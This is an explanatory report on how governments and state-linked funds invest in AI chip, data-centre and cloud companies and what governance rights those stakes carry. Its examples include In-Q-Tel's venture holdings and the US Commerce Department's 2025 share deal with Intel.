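# National security investors in AI infrastructure companies and their governance rights over compute

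## What is a state-linked investor, and what rights can it hold over compute?

A state-linked investor is a ministry, a government-funded venture fund or a sovereign wealth fund that invests on behalf of a state. Some of these investors now own shares in companies that supply compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. The US government bought shares on a large scale during the 2008 financial crisis to rescue failing banks and car makers. More recently, it has bought them to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. By February 2026 it had committed $10 billion in exchange for shares, most of it in the chip maker Intel, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS.

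A shareholding is a claim on a company's profits and assets. Whether it also gives the investor a say over how the company uses its chips depends on the type of company and the contract terms the investor negotiated.

### The layers of compute

Different companies often design and manufacture AI chips. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips and relies on the Taiwanese firm TSMC to make them. Data-centre and cloud operators install the chips, power them and rent them out. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the chips to train AI systems and to answer users' requests. Some firms work at more than one of these layers, and Google works at all of them.

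A chip maker can choose its customers, but it has no say over the jobs its chips run after delivery. In August 2025, during a debate in Washington about a remote off-switch for exported chips, NVIDIA rejected the idea and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that a bill then before Congress would have required exported chips to verify their location but would not have mandated an off-switch. A government that owns a tenth of a chip maker can therefore hope to influence future sales, but its stake gives it no control over chips already delivered.

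One company can own a data centre while another owns the chips inside it and a third uses them. Abilene, Texas, is a site of frontier compute, meaning the largest clusters of the most advanced chips. According to a press report quoted by Siegler, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site, Oracle agreed to lease it for 15 years and to buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips to put there, and OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, also lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. A shareholder in Crusoe therefore owns part of a landlord, while OpenAI chooses which models to train. For the site next door, Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) names Microsoft as the owner of the chips and as their likely user.

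A customer's contract determines how long it keeps that choice. Anthropic rents capacity in the Colossus clusters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. SpaceX may want the machines for itself, since it told investors in May 2026 that it was also training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, in a prospectus passage reproduced by Willison (2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that either side can leave on 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in January and March 2027. Musk had already said that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. By contrast, neither party can cancel Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment except after a default, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges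 largely on deals*, a Reuters story from September 2026.

For chips already in place, the operator is usually the firm that matters most. Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They argue that Washington could regulate deployed chips through American operators abroad, and that a country gains little sovereignty from building data centres at home if foreign firms run them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see and run the machines. Shares fall under legal sovereignty, so an investor who wants to see or run the machines has to negotiate for those rights.

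### Who invests for the state

Ministries and departments invest directly. The US Commerce Department's deal with Intel gave the government a passive stake of about a tenth, meaning the government gave up board seats and most independent voting.

A strategic venture fund takes small stakes in young firms to get their technology to security agencies. The best-known is In-Q-Tel, which the Central Intelligence Agency helped set up in 1999.

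Sovereign wealth funds invest national savings, often abroad. Abu Dhabi's fund Mubadala is a founding partner of MGX, an investment company that specialises in AI. Reuters named MGX, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle among the companies that were to share the costs of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. The Stargate company had put no money into the Abilene campus, which is often called a Stargate site, according to a press report that Siegler quotes. Investing in Stargate therefore did not by itself give an investor a stake in the campus.

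### Five classes of rights, and the instruments that carry them

Lawyers treat a shareholding as a bundle of rights, and the parties can negotiate each one. *A Strategic Investor* (Moyer, 2026), a paper on Pentagon shareholdings, sorts these rights into five classes. The right-hand column below applies this scheme to a data-centre firm.

| Class | What the holder gets | At a data-centre firm |
|---|---|---|
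| Economic | Profits, dividends, priority when the firm pays out | A share of the rent that customers pay |
| Control | Votes, board seats, vetoes over listed decisions | Blocking a sale of the firm, or a large lease if the contract lists leases |
| Information | Confidential financial and operating data | Customer names, chip counts and usage, if the contract lists them |
| Transfer | Limits on who may buy shares or gain control later | Keeping a rival state's fund out |
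| Enforcement | Covenants (binding promises), clawbacks, step-in rights | Security standards; taking over operations after a default |

The step-in right is the only right in the table that comes close to letting an investor choose what runs on the chips, and the investor could normally use it only after the company had failed in some way.

Four instruments carry most of these rights. Common stock ordinarily gives its holder a vote in board elections and is paid last. Preferred stock is paid before common stock and often comes with more control, such as a board seat or a veto over mergers. A warrant is an option to buy new shares later at a fixed price, and it gives its holder no votes or right to information until it is exercised. A golden share has little or no economic value but carries consent rights or the right to appoint a board member; the US government took one in US Steel in 2025.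 Moyer describes the extreme version, an automatic override of any board decision, but most golden shares cover only a written list of decisions.

These labels are a poor guide to the terms of a particular deal. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense bought $400 million of convertible preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, together with a warrant. The deal made the department the largest shareholder but gave it no votes or board seat. Instead, the department got covenants that require MP Materials to build specified facilities and bar it from selling magnets, major assets or shares to prohibited buyers. If the company breaks them, the department can call in its loans, sue for damages or stop buying. Moyer recommends this deal as a model because he doubts that the department has the staff to be a competent board member and thinks that golden shares and board seats should be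 rare.

AI developers separate voting power from economic ownership even further. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a founders' company will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, have the same economic rights as the shares offered to the public but ordinarily no vote. A state fund could invest billions in shares like these without getting a vote at the annual meeting.

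### Directors and observers

An investor that wants a presence at board meetings can ask for the right to name a director or an observer. An observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. Naming a director seems the stronger right, but it is awkward for a government because, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors do not work for the investor that named them.

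Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) reviews three recent rulings on directors chosen by investors. A director owes duties of care and loyalty to the company and to all its stockholders together. In one case, preferred stockholders complained that the director they had chosen voted with the rest of the board to remove their special rights. The court held that they had no contractual right to a director who would protect them. An investor may consult its director, but both risk a lawsuit if the investor orders the director to do something the investor knows will harm the company.

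Porsche owned 5% of Zync, a start-up that made entertainment systems for cars. Zync could not borrow without the approval of Porsche's director, who was a Porsche employee. The start-up alleged that he refused to act without instructions from Porsche, and that two rescue financings collapsed as a result, forcing it to shut down. In May 2026, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster let the claims go forward, though no trial has tested them. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein explain in *Chancery Finds Potential Liability for Blocking Company Financings Despite Contractual Veto Rights* that Porsche could have blocked a financing to protect its own interests, but not solely to harm Zync. They advise investors to hold vetoes directly by contract rather than through directors. By that reasoning, a government with a security objection would seem to be legally safe if it used its own veto and recorded its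 reasons.

Board observers avoid the loyalty problem because they can openly represent the state that appointed them, but they cannot vote. *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Hardiman, 2019) illustrates this tradeoff. A federal appeals court had to decide whether two observers were similar enough to directors to share liability for a misleading share prospectus. Judge Hardiman, writing for the majority, held that they were not, because observers cannot vote, shareholders cannot remove them, and they are loyal to whoever appointed them. The company had warned investors that the two might "significantly influence" the board, but Hardiman wrote that the possibility of influence "is not a grant of power at all". Judge Cowen dissented because Congress had required only "similar" functions. The ruling concerns securities liability and does not set general rules for observers.

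The law firm Stradley Ronon recommends that companies let board observers use confidential documents only to monitor the investment. It also notes that courts have disagreed about whether a company loses legal privilege over advice that an observer sees. This gives a company a reason to exclude observers from meetings while its lawyers give advice, which at a compute firm may well cover export controls.

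### Formal and informal control

The control described so far is formal, meaning it rests on written rights that a court can enforce. Governments also have informal control when a firm complies with a request because the government making it buys from the firm, licenses it or can punish it.

The agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic is a private example of the difference between a documented right and a claimed one. The 90-day exit is in the filings, and a judge could apply it. Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but Fortune (2026) noted that the companies' press release contained no such clause. That right may be in an unpublished contract, or it may exist only in Musk's post.

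States have more leverage over companies than Musk does. The US government owns no stake in Nvidia or AMD, yet it receives part of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for allowing those sales, according to CSIS. Export licensing is a formal power, but it also gives a state informal control when a company concedes on an unrelated matter to keep getting licences.

This makes the effect of a shareholding hard to measure. If Intel does what the Commerce Department wants, the cause may be the department's shares or Intel's dependence on Washington for export permissions and contracts. CSIS lists the conflict between the government's roles as investor and regulator among the risks of government stakes. A useful test is what the government could do if the company refused. The control is formal if the government could go to court to enforce a specific clause. If its recourse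 is to give the next contract to a competitor, the shares probably had little to do with its influence.

### One lease and three investors

Take an invented Delaware company, Tarn Compute, which runs three clusters in the United States. A foreign AI developer offers to rent the whole of the largest one for four years. Three arms of the home government have invested in Tarn:

- The commerce department owns 10% of the common stock. It has no board seat and has promised to vote as the board recommends.
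- A strategic venture fund owns 1%, sends an observer to board meetings and receives a monthly report on customers and chip use.
- The defence department holds a golden share. Tarn needs its consent to sell the company, to move chips abroad, or to commit more than a quarter of its capacity to a foreign customer.

The venture fund learns about the lease first because its observer receives the draft in the board papers. The observer can ask who owns the customer but cannot vote. If the observer agreement allows the papers to be used only for monitoring the investment, the observer cannot forward them to the defence department without permission. The fund should negotiate permission to share them within the government before it invests.

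The commerce department gets no vote on the deal, because renting out capacity is Tarn's ordinary business and the board can approve it alone. If this were Tarn's only cluster, stockholders might have to vote, because Delaware law requires a stockholder vote on a lease of substantially all of a company's assets. The department would then vote its 10% as the board recommended, though it could sell its shares if it disliked the result.

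The defence department can block the lease only because of the last item on its list. Without that item it would have no basis to object, since a lease doesn't sell the company or move any chips. Tarn's lawyers might also try signing two smaller leases with two affiliates of the same customer, each for just under a quarter of capacity, and a carelessly drafted clause would allow this.

A refusal stops only this lease, and Tarn continues to manage the cluster. The defence department cannot pick the next customer, run its own jobs on the chips or undo leases that Tarn signed before the golden share existed. To use the chips itself, the department must rent them or turn to emergency law, for example by placing a rated order, which a supplier must fill ahead of ordinary business.

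Now suppose the defence department has no golden share but already rents a third of Tarn's capacity. If its procurement office called to object, Tarn's directors might end the talks with the foreign developer, and they would have a sound business reason to do so. But if the foreign lease were worth more than the government's business, ignoring the call would be just as sound.

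## What do strategic venture funds get for their money?

The fund that held 1% of Tarn Compute could read the board papers but could not block any decisions. In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed fund, invests on similar terms, and the shares it gets are almost incidental. In its larger deals, most of the money pays a young company to adapt a product for intelligence or defence agencies. Those agencies also learn early what start-ups are building.

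### From an agency's problem to a pilot

In-Q-Tel is an independent nonprofit corporation. A charter agreement and annual contracts bind it to the CIA, according to the tax return in Siviq's *In Q Tel Inc*. Smith (2014), in *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA*, put the charter's term at five years and noted that In-Q-Tel keeps the returns on its shares for its own purposes, so a successful investment enlarges the fund and pays the CIA no dividend.

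In-Q-Tel took in $132.1 million in the year to March 2025, including $114.2 million in contributions and grants. *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) gives a similar figure of about $100 million a year in taxpayer money. In the earlier returns collected in ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc*, contributions stayed between $99 million and $124 million in every year from 2019 to 2024. Total revenue varied far more, from $324 million in the year to March 2021 to $108 million three years later, probably because it includes gains and losses on the portfolio.

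The CIA now shares In-Q-Tel with many other agencies. In the slides *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology* (2026), In-Q-Tel vice president Rubinson compares these agencies to limited partners, the outside investors who supply a venture fund's money. His list includes the FBI, the National Security Agency and, from 2026, the Department of Energy. In October 2026 the Pentagon's research arm signed an agreement for access to In-Q-Tel's scouting and portfolio. The agreement covers six fields, including applied AI, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026).

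An investment ideally starts with a problem an agency wants to solve. In-Q-Tel's staff then look for companies that might solve it. German reports that they examine about 1,000 companies a year, partly by reading trade publications and cold-calling founders. In-house specialists vet the technology, the finances and the company's security. One chief executive told a researcher at the Air Force Institute of Technology in 2004 that "a bunch of PhDs" had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions no commercial customer had asked.

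If the company passes, In-Q-Tel can offer it a work programme, which the fund now calls a technology development agreement. In-Q-Tel pays the company to modify its product to suit an agency, and may take shares or warrants as well. The agency tries the result in a pilot and decides whether to adopt it. In-Q-Tel also makes small share-only investments when it likes the technology but asks for no changes.

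In-Q-Tel's favourite example is the mapping company Keyhole. It invested in 2003, when Keyhole wanted to build a tool for the Pentagon's mapping agency. By In-Q-Tel's account, the agency was using the technology to support troops in Iraq within weeks. Google later bought Keyhole and turned the product into Google Earth.

### What the contract gives the fund

Rubinson's slides describe In-Q-Tel as a "non-controlling investor" with "Board Observer/information rights". They put its equity investments at $250,000 to $500,000 and its technology development agreements at up to $5 million. The fund can also lend money or take warrants. In-Q-Tel's earlier slides, from 2024, list the same rights but cap the development agreements at $3 million, which was also the top of the range in *Venture capitalism for spy games* (Coster, 2013).

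Strategic venture funds do not get access to board meetings in every deal. An In-Q-Tel job notice published by NVCA, the venture industry's trade association, asks partners to act as board observers "on targeted investments". Ordinary venture firms usually take at least one directorship, as Huang (2018) explains in *Bridging the Gap Between Silicon Valley and the Capital Beltway*. In-Q-Tel probably loses little by not having a director, since a director would owe loyalty to the company and the fund's stake is too small to justify a seat anyway.

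The strongest formal right in such a deal is likely to be in the development agreement, which makes In-Q-Tel a paying customer and lists what the company has promised to deliver. If the company fails to deliver, the fund has an ordinary contract claim. This gives the fund some control over the features of one version of one product, but none over whom else the company supplies. A cloud company could finish such a project without changing how it allocates its chips.

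### Chip, cloud and AI companies in the portfolio

In-Q-Tel had made more than 850 investments by April 2026, about 15% of them in companies based outside the United States. It reports more than 75 microelectronics deals over nearly two decades. The table below draws on In-Q-Tel's lists of new holdings in the *IQT Quarterly Recap* of early 2025, the later editions of January 2026 and mid-2026, and the *Quarterly Recap Blog* of April 2026.

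| Company | Business | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda | Rents out clusters of Nvidia chips | Early 2025 |
| Sakana AI | Develops AI models | January 2026 |
| Syntiant | Low-power AI chips for devices | January 2026 |
| EdgeCortix | AI chips for use outside data centres | January 2026 |
| Prometheus Hyperscale | Builds data centres for AI and cloud work | April 2026 |
| Eridu | Networking chips for AI data centres | April 2026 |
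| Sygaldry | AI servers that include quantum processors | April 2026 |
| Odyssey | AI models that simulate the physical world | Mid-2026 |
| Mueon | Compact computing modules for data centres | Mid-2026 |

In-Q-Tel announces most of its investments but keeps some private, so the list is incomplete. The companies it announces are mostly young suppliers. None of these four lists includes a leading chip maker, a giant cloud company or a developer of the strongest models.

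Of the companies compared here, Lambda is the most closely tied to the compute in question. It ran a dozen American data centres in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud provider Lambda reportedly raising $350M round* (2026). Lambda announced that In-Q-Tel was one of many new investors, including Nvidia, in its $480 million funding round of February 2025. In-Q-Tel has not disclosed how much it invested or what rights it received. If it invested its usual equity maximum of $500,000, it supplied about 0.1% of the round. Mueon's $65 million round of October 2026 was smaller, but Intel Capital's *Mueon Raises $65M in Series A Funding* (2026) lists Maverick Silicon as the lead investor and In-Q-Tel as one of seven other participants.

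In-Q-Tel's tax return for the year to March 2025 lists a payment of $874,999 for "technology development" to Next Silicon, an Israeli company that designs processors for supercomputers. The fund has therefore paid a chip designer to do specific work, but what it asked for and whether any agency used the result are not public.

### What the cheques would buy

In-Q-Tel's contribution is very small compared with what chip start-ups now raise. Semiconductor Engineering's *Startup Funding* (2026) counted 80 companies that raised over $8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about $100 million each. In-Q-Tel's largest standard equity cheque is half of one percent of that average.

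The gap is wider for chips. Lambda has charged roughly $2.49 an hour for an Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. In-Q-Tel puts at most $5 million into a development agreement, which would rent about 230 H100s for a year at that price. Oracle agreed to buy about 400,000 newer chips for Abilene. In-Q-Tel's revenue for the year to March 2025 would rent that many H100s for five and a half days, and selling everything the fund owns would pay for about six more weeks.

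Governments therefore can't use strategic venture funds to buy frontier compute, and the funds weren't designed for that. The better argument for a small investment is that it gets an agency close to a company before the company becomes large and expensive.

### The British, NATO and Pentagon funds

Other governments have copied the idea with different instruments. The British government and the state-owned British Business Bank set up the National Security Strategic Investment Fund in 2018. It invests in companies both directly and through private venture funds. In 2023 it joined a £42 million round in Quantum Motion, which builds silicon quantum processors.

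The NATO Innovation Fund has over €1 billion from 24 allied governments. In 2024 it was one of three lead investors in a $15 million round for Fractile, a London start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Lead investors normally negotiate the terms of a round, so the fund probably had more say at Fractile than In-Q-Tel had at Lambda. But Fractile was then a design company and had no large clusters for an investor to direct.

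The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, founded in 2022, is mainly a lender. Its first direct-loan programme offered companies between $10 million and $150 million for equipment, many times what In-Q-Tel invests. A lender has no vote, but it can demand repayment if the borrower breaks a covenant, as the Pentagon can at MP Materials. The office's best-known borrowers, MP Materials and the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, don't make chips or run data centres. If the office lent to a data-centre company on similar terms, its covenants could give it more influence than a board observer has, particularly if the company were short of cash.

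### Evidence on results

In-Q-Tel measures its success by how many products agencies test and then adopt. Smith reported in 2014 that the fund had reviewed 13,500 business plans, invested in 225 companies and placed over 70% of those companies in pilots with intelligence agencies. That is a respectable rate for start-ups selling to secretive buyers, but a pilot is only a trial. The figure also has no comparison group, and agencies might have found some of these products without the fund's help.

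In 2001, Business Executives for National Security, an American nonprofit, convened an outside panel to review In-Q-Tel. The panel endorsed the fund's business model and was more worried about the CIA's ability to adopt the technology the fund found. But the fund was only two years old, so the review is weak evidence about its later record.

In-Q-Tel also points to the private money that follows its own. Smith put the ratio at $11 of venture capital for every dollar from In-Q-Tel, and by 2025 the fund was claiming about $40. This ratio is weak evidence of influence because it rises whenever funding rounds get bigger, whether or not the other investors care that In-Q-Tel is there. If In-Q-Tel put $500,000 into Lambda's round, the ratio there was about 960 to one, and it would be odd to conclude that the fund attracted the other $479.5 million.

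In-Q-Tel's backing does seem to matter to some investors and customers. Paul Kwan of the venture firm General Catalyst told German that his firm had co-invested after noticing In-Q-Tel's early picks, and that he valued its technical vetting. The founder of Oculis Labs, a security start-up, told Coster that In-Q-Tel's investment put "a little halo" around his company in the eyes of government clients. Bounce Imaging, which makes a throwable camera, had about $1 million in annual business before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018 and expected $15 million in 2025. These favorable accounts come from successful companies, and failed ones are harder to find and interview.

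Research on government venture capital in general has better comparisons. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) covers companies in 25 countries. Those with both government and private investors raised more than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with only government money. They were also more likely to go public or be acquired, largely because they had raised more. In-Q-Tel invests alongside private funds, so its companies resemble the group that did best. The study doesn't fully establish that government investment caused these results, since government funds may join companies that were already promising. It also measures commercial outcomes, which don't show whether a company was useful to an intelligence agency.

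Another concern is that trustees' financial interests could influence which companies a fund backs. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection to a company the fund had backed. Some overlap follows from In-Q-Tel's model of investing alongside venture firms. Coster noted that it often invested with Kleiner Perkins and Greylock, whose partners sat on its board.

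According to In-Q-Tel's latest tax return, trustees must disclose conflicts of interest and recuse themselves from the decision, though a majority of the board members without a conflict can waive the recusal. The return also lists a $593,748 transaction involving a trustee, which is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. Recusal covers the vote on a particular deal but does less about the earlier stage, when well-connected trustees may influence which start-ups the staff hear about.

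### Can a small investor steer a company?

If In-Q-Tel had a board observer at a company like Lambda, the observer would probably see planned data centres, large customer contracts and chip orders in the board papers months before the public heard of them. As at Tarn, the observer could only ask questions, but a question about a new customer might lead the directors to examine that customer more closely.

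Much of what the agencies learn, though, doesn't depend on owning shares. In-Q-Tel writes up its research on start-ups for them, including start-ups it never funds. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told German that a CIA science director had summed up the benefit as "no surprises", because whenever someone brought him a new technology, In-Q-Tel had already briefed him on it. The fund also sees a company's finances and meets its leaders during vetting, before it invests. Owning shares lets the fund keep getting information afterwards.

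German does report a case in which a funded company changed its approach. Altaeros had built a self-flying blimp that carried a communications antenna, and an undisclosed government agency was interested. The blimp ripped apart at the demonstration. Altaeros had been trying to make everything itself, and the agency suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the two suppliers the US military used. The company did so, and the blimp worked. The story comes from In-Q-Tel's chief of staff, who has an interest in telling it, but it is specific and believable.

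In-Q-Tel had brought the two sides together, but the advice came from a prospective customer, and Altaeros could have ignored it and lost the sale. This was informal control, as defined earlier. The public record seems to contain no case in which In-Q-Tel used its rights as a shareholder to change a company's decision. This is only moderate evidence that it has never done so, since boardroom conversations are private and many of the fund's customers are secret. But it would be expected of an investor that describes itself as non-controlling.

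The prospect of government sales also explains why companies want In-Q-Tel as an investor. Sven Kruck of the German drone maker Quantum Systems told Reuters that In-Q-Tel and other American investors had helped the company win work with the CIA and FBI (The Jerusalem Post, *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*). Michael Dodd, the Pentagon official behind the October 2026 agreement, likewise said his department was becoming a "rapid customer" for young companies.

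This kind of influence weakens as a company grows. A start-up with $1 million in sales will listen carefully to an agency that might buy a thousand units. Lambda raised over $1.5 billion in November 2025 in a round led by the holding company TWG Global (Lambda, 2025), and by August 2026 it was reportedly discussing up to $3 billion more. Lambda could ignore In-Q-Tel's advice with little consequence unless the agencies behind the fund were also renting a large share of its chips.

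## What rights has the US government gained in chip and computing firms?

In August 2025 the US Commerce Department took shares in Intel worth about $11 billion, which made the government the company's largest stockholder. The department has no contractual right to Intel's internal data. In-Q-Tel usually gets that right from start-ups, even though its standard share purchase is at most $500,000.

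### The Intel agreement

Intel designs chips and makes them in its own factories. Paisner (2026), a stockholder who is suing over the deal, says in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* that Intel had lost its place as the largest chip manufacturer to TSMC by 2017 and then largely missed the AI boom. Intel was also the biggest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided more than $52 billion to support US chip making. The Commerce Department had awarded it up to $7.8 billion for factories in four states. A second award of roughly $3 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies in a special facility.

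By mid-2025 the government had paid $2.2 billion of the factory grants. The agreement of 22 August turned the rest of both awards into a share purchase. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government would release $5.695 billion in factory grants early and continue paying $3.175 billion under Secure Enclave, for a total of $8.87 billion. In return, Intel would issue 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47 each.

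Commerce received 274.6 million of those shares when the deal closed on 27 August. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, and Commerce gets one of them for every $20 the government pays Intel under the Secure Enclave programme. Some had left escrow by the end of 2025, according to Intel's *Earnings (Loss) Per Share and Stockholders' Equity*. If the programme ends for any reason with money unpaid, Commerce gets half of the shares still in escrow for nothing (79 million if the government had made no payments), and Intel cancels the other half.

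Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, describes the holding as passive, with no board seat or information rights. Commerce must vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against any that it does not. Apart from cases where the law requires a different vote, it may vote freely only on:

- an action that would break the share agreement or the warrants;
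- a proposal to end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government;
- anything that would seriously impair Intel's ability to keep its promises under the agreement.

The broadest exception covers harm to the company's relationship with the government. A plan to sell the factories that make Secure Enclave chips would arguably qualify, and a decision to abandon the programme might too. But Commerce can use the exception only in stockholder votes, where it has less than a tenth of the shares, and stockholders almost never vote on customers, prices or production.

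Before the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government would take non-voting shares so that it could not sway Intel's management, Newsday reported. Instead, the government took voting shares and promised the board its votes. Paisner objects that the directors "grabbed the voting power" for themselves. The objection has some merit, because if every share votes, including those in escrow, the board can now win a contested majority vote with the support of just under 46% of the other stockholders' shares. The government would vote against a hedge fund that tried to replace Intel's directors.

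The Commerce Department also could not transfer the shares for a year, and it may now sell them only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells to many investors. It therefore cannot transfer the whole block to a single buyer, such as a friendly American company or an allied state's wealth fund.

### How large is the stake?

Press reports usually put the US government's stake in Intel at 10%, and Paisner puts it at 9.9%. The 9.9% figure is the new shares as a percentage of the 4,377 million shares that existed before the deal. After Intel issued the new shares, the government's stake was 9.0% of the enlarged company, and more than a third of that stake was in escrow.

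Intel has since sold more shares. Intel (2026) reported 5,026 million shares outstanding on 17 April 2026, after issuing more in December 2025. It sold another 242.1 million at $95 each in August 2026, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026). The right-hand column below shows what the government would own if it could exercise all its warrants, which cover another 240.5 million shares.

| Point in time | Intel shares (millions) | Government stake | Stake with all warrants |
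|---|---|---|---|
| After the August 2025 deal | 4,810 | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| April 2026 | 5,026 | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| After the August 2026 sale | 5,268 | 8.2% | 12.2% |

The last row assumes that Intel issued no other shares after April and that Commerce has sold none since the resale ban ended. Although the stake has shrunk as a percentage, it was worth about $41 billion at $95 a share, more than four times what the government paid out.

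### How the warrants discourage a sale of the factories

The warrants let Commerce buy shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51%. They expire in August 2030.

If Intel sold the factories while its shares stood at $95, the Commerce Department could use its warrants to buy new shares worth $22.8 billion for $4.8 billion. The other stockholders would bear most of the discount of about $18 billion, because their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. Directors considering a bid for the factories would have to subtract that loss from the price offered. The warrants therefore discourage a sale, and the government needs no vote or board seat to exercise them.

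The deterrent was much smaller at the start. When the deal was announced, Intel's market value was about $108 billion, according to Fortune (2025), or roughly $25 a share. At that price, the discount would have been only $1.1 billion. The rise in Intel's share price has made the deterrent about sixteen times as large without any renegotiation.

The warrants are a weaker protection than a consent right. Intel could sell 49% of its foundry business without triggering them, and a rich enough buyer could cover the cost of triggering them in a full sale. A takeover of Intel as a whole might not trigger them either, since Intel would still own the factories. The warrants would also be worth nothing if Intel's shares fell below $20, which is when the company would be most tempted to sell.

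### What the government gave up

Commerce had more formal control over Intel's building plans before it became a stockholder. Under their 2024 grant agreement, Commerce paid Intel as construction reached set milestones. If Intel missed the final deadline for a project, Commerce could suspend or end payments. It could also claim part of a project's cash flow above certain thresholds.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing lists the terms that were dropped: the milestones, the share of cash flow, workforce rules beyond what the law requires, and most other restrictions. Roytburg notes that the claims attached to the $2.2 billion Intel had already received were also dropped.

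In July 2025 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company would slow construction of its Ohio factory to match demand. Under the old agreement, a long enough delay would have let Commerce withhold money. Commerce has now paid the money, and its shares give it no right to object to the schedule.

Some of Intel's grant conditions still apply. They limit expanding chip production in certain foreign countries, joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities, and deals that would give prohibited buyers control of the company. If Intel breaks them, Commerce may be able to demand repayment. Commerce has these rights because it made the grant, and would have them even if it owned no shares.

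In *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025), the law professor James Tierney argues that the public took on a shareholder's risk without a shareholder's control, and warns that other companies will demand the same terms. He gives little weight to the warrants, which do restrain Intel on the one matter they cover. Lutnick had presented the deal mainly as a better bargain for taxpayers, and by that measure it has gone very well so far. But it gave the government less control over what Intel builds than the grant had.

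### The risks Intel disclosed

Intel warned investors in its August 2025 notice that the government's interests might differ from those of other stockholders. It said the government's stake could discourage others from proposing mergers or partnerships because the government also regulates Intel. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, also warned that foreign governments might apply their subsidy laws to it because the US government is a part owner.

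Intel's most revealing warnings are about its contract with the government. Commerce can amend the agreement on its own to comply with future changes in federal law, and no other agency or branch of government has promised to support the deal. Intel also noted that enforcing a contract against the government is uncertain, because the government has legal defences that a private investor lacks. Commerce's promise to vote with the board is therefore less secure than the same promise from a pension fund. Companies list even remote risks in such notices to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts.

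The government's stake in Intel could limit the company's ability to challenge patents. In a case involving a company called Tianma, the head of the US patent office read Supreme Court precedent as barring companies under a government's control from challenging patents before the office's trial board. According to Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy*, lawyers saw a possible opening for the same argument against Intel. Intel could reply that an investor who has promised its votes to the board has very little control. Under the ruling, the percentage owned also does not necessarily settle the question.

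### Has the stake changed anything at Intel?

The clearest case of the government swaying Intel came before it owned any shares, when Intel agreed to the deal that gave it a stake. On 7 August 2025, President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later, where Trump later recalled telling him that the United States should have 10% of Intel.

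*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents reported by WIRED. According to Intel's notes of a call, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the government's goodwill could help Intel, including in its dealings with customers. According to the board minutes, the directors found the terms unattractive as they stood. They approved the deal two days later.

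Intel's lawyers deny that the board gave in to extortion. They say it negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The notes are good evidence of what Intel heard, since Intel's own staff wrote them, but not of what Commerce would have done if Intel had refused. Still, Commerce controlled billions of dollars that Intel was counting on, so it did not need shares to make the threat credible.

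No case has become public since then in which Commerce used its shares, votes or warrants to change an Intel decision. The deal's terms make this unsurprising. However, a private phone call would leave little public trace.

The evidence that Washington's stake has attracted customers to Intel is suggestive at best. Apple and Tesla were showing interest in Intel's manufacturing by May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough* (2026), but interest is weaker evidence than an order. An executive who wants Washington's goodwill might well place an order with a company it partly owns. But demand for Intel's processors had also recovered by then, and Tan had built his own ties with the leaders of large technology companies.

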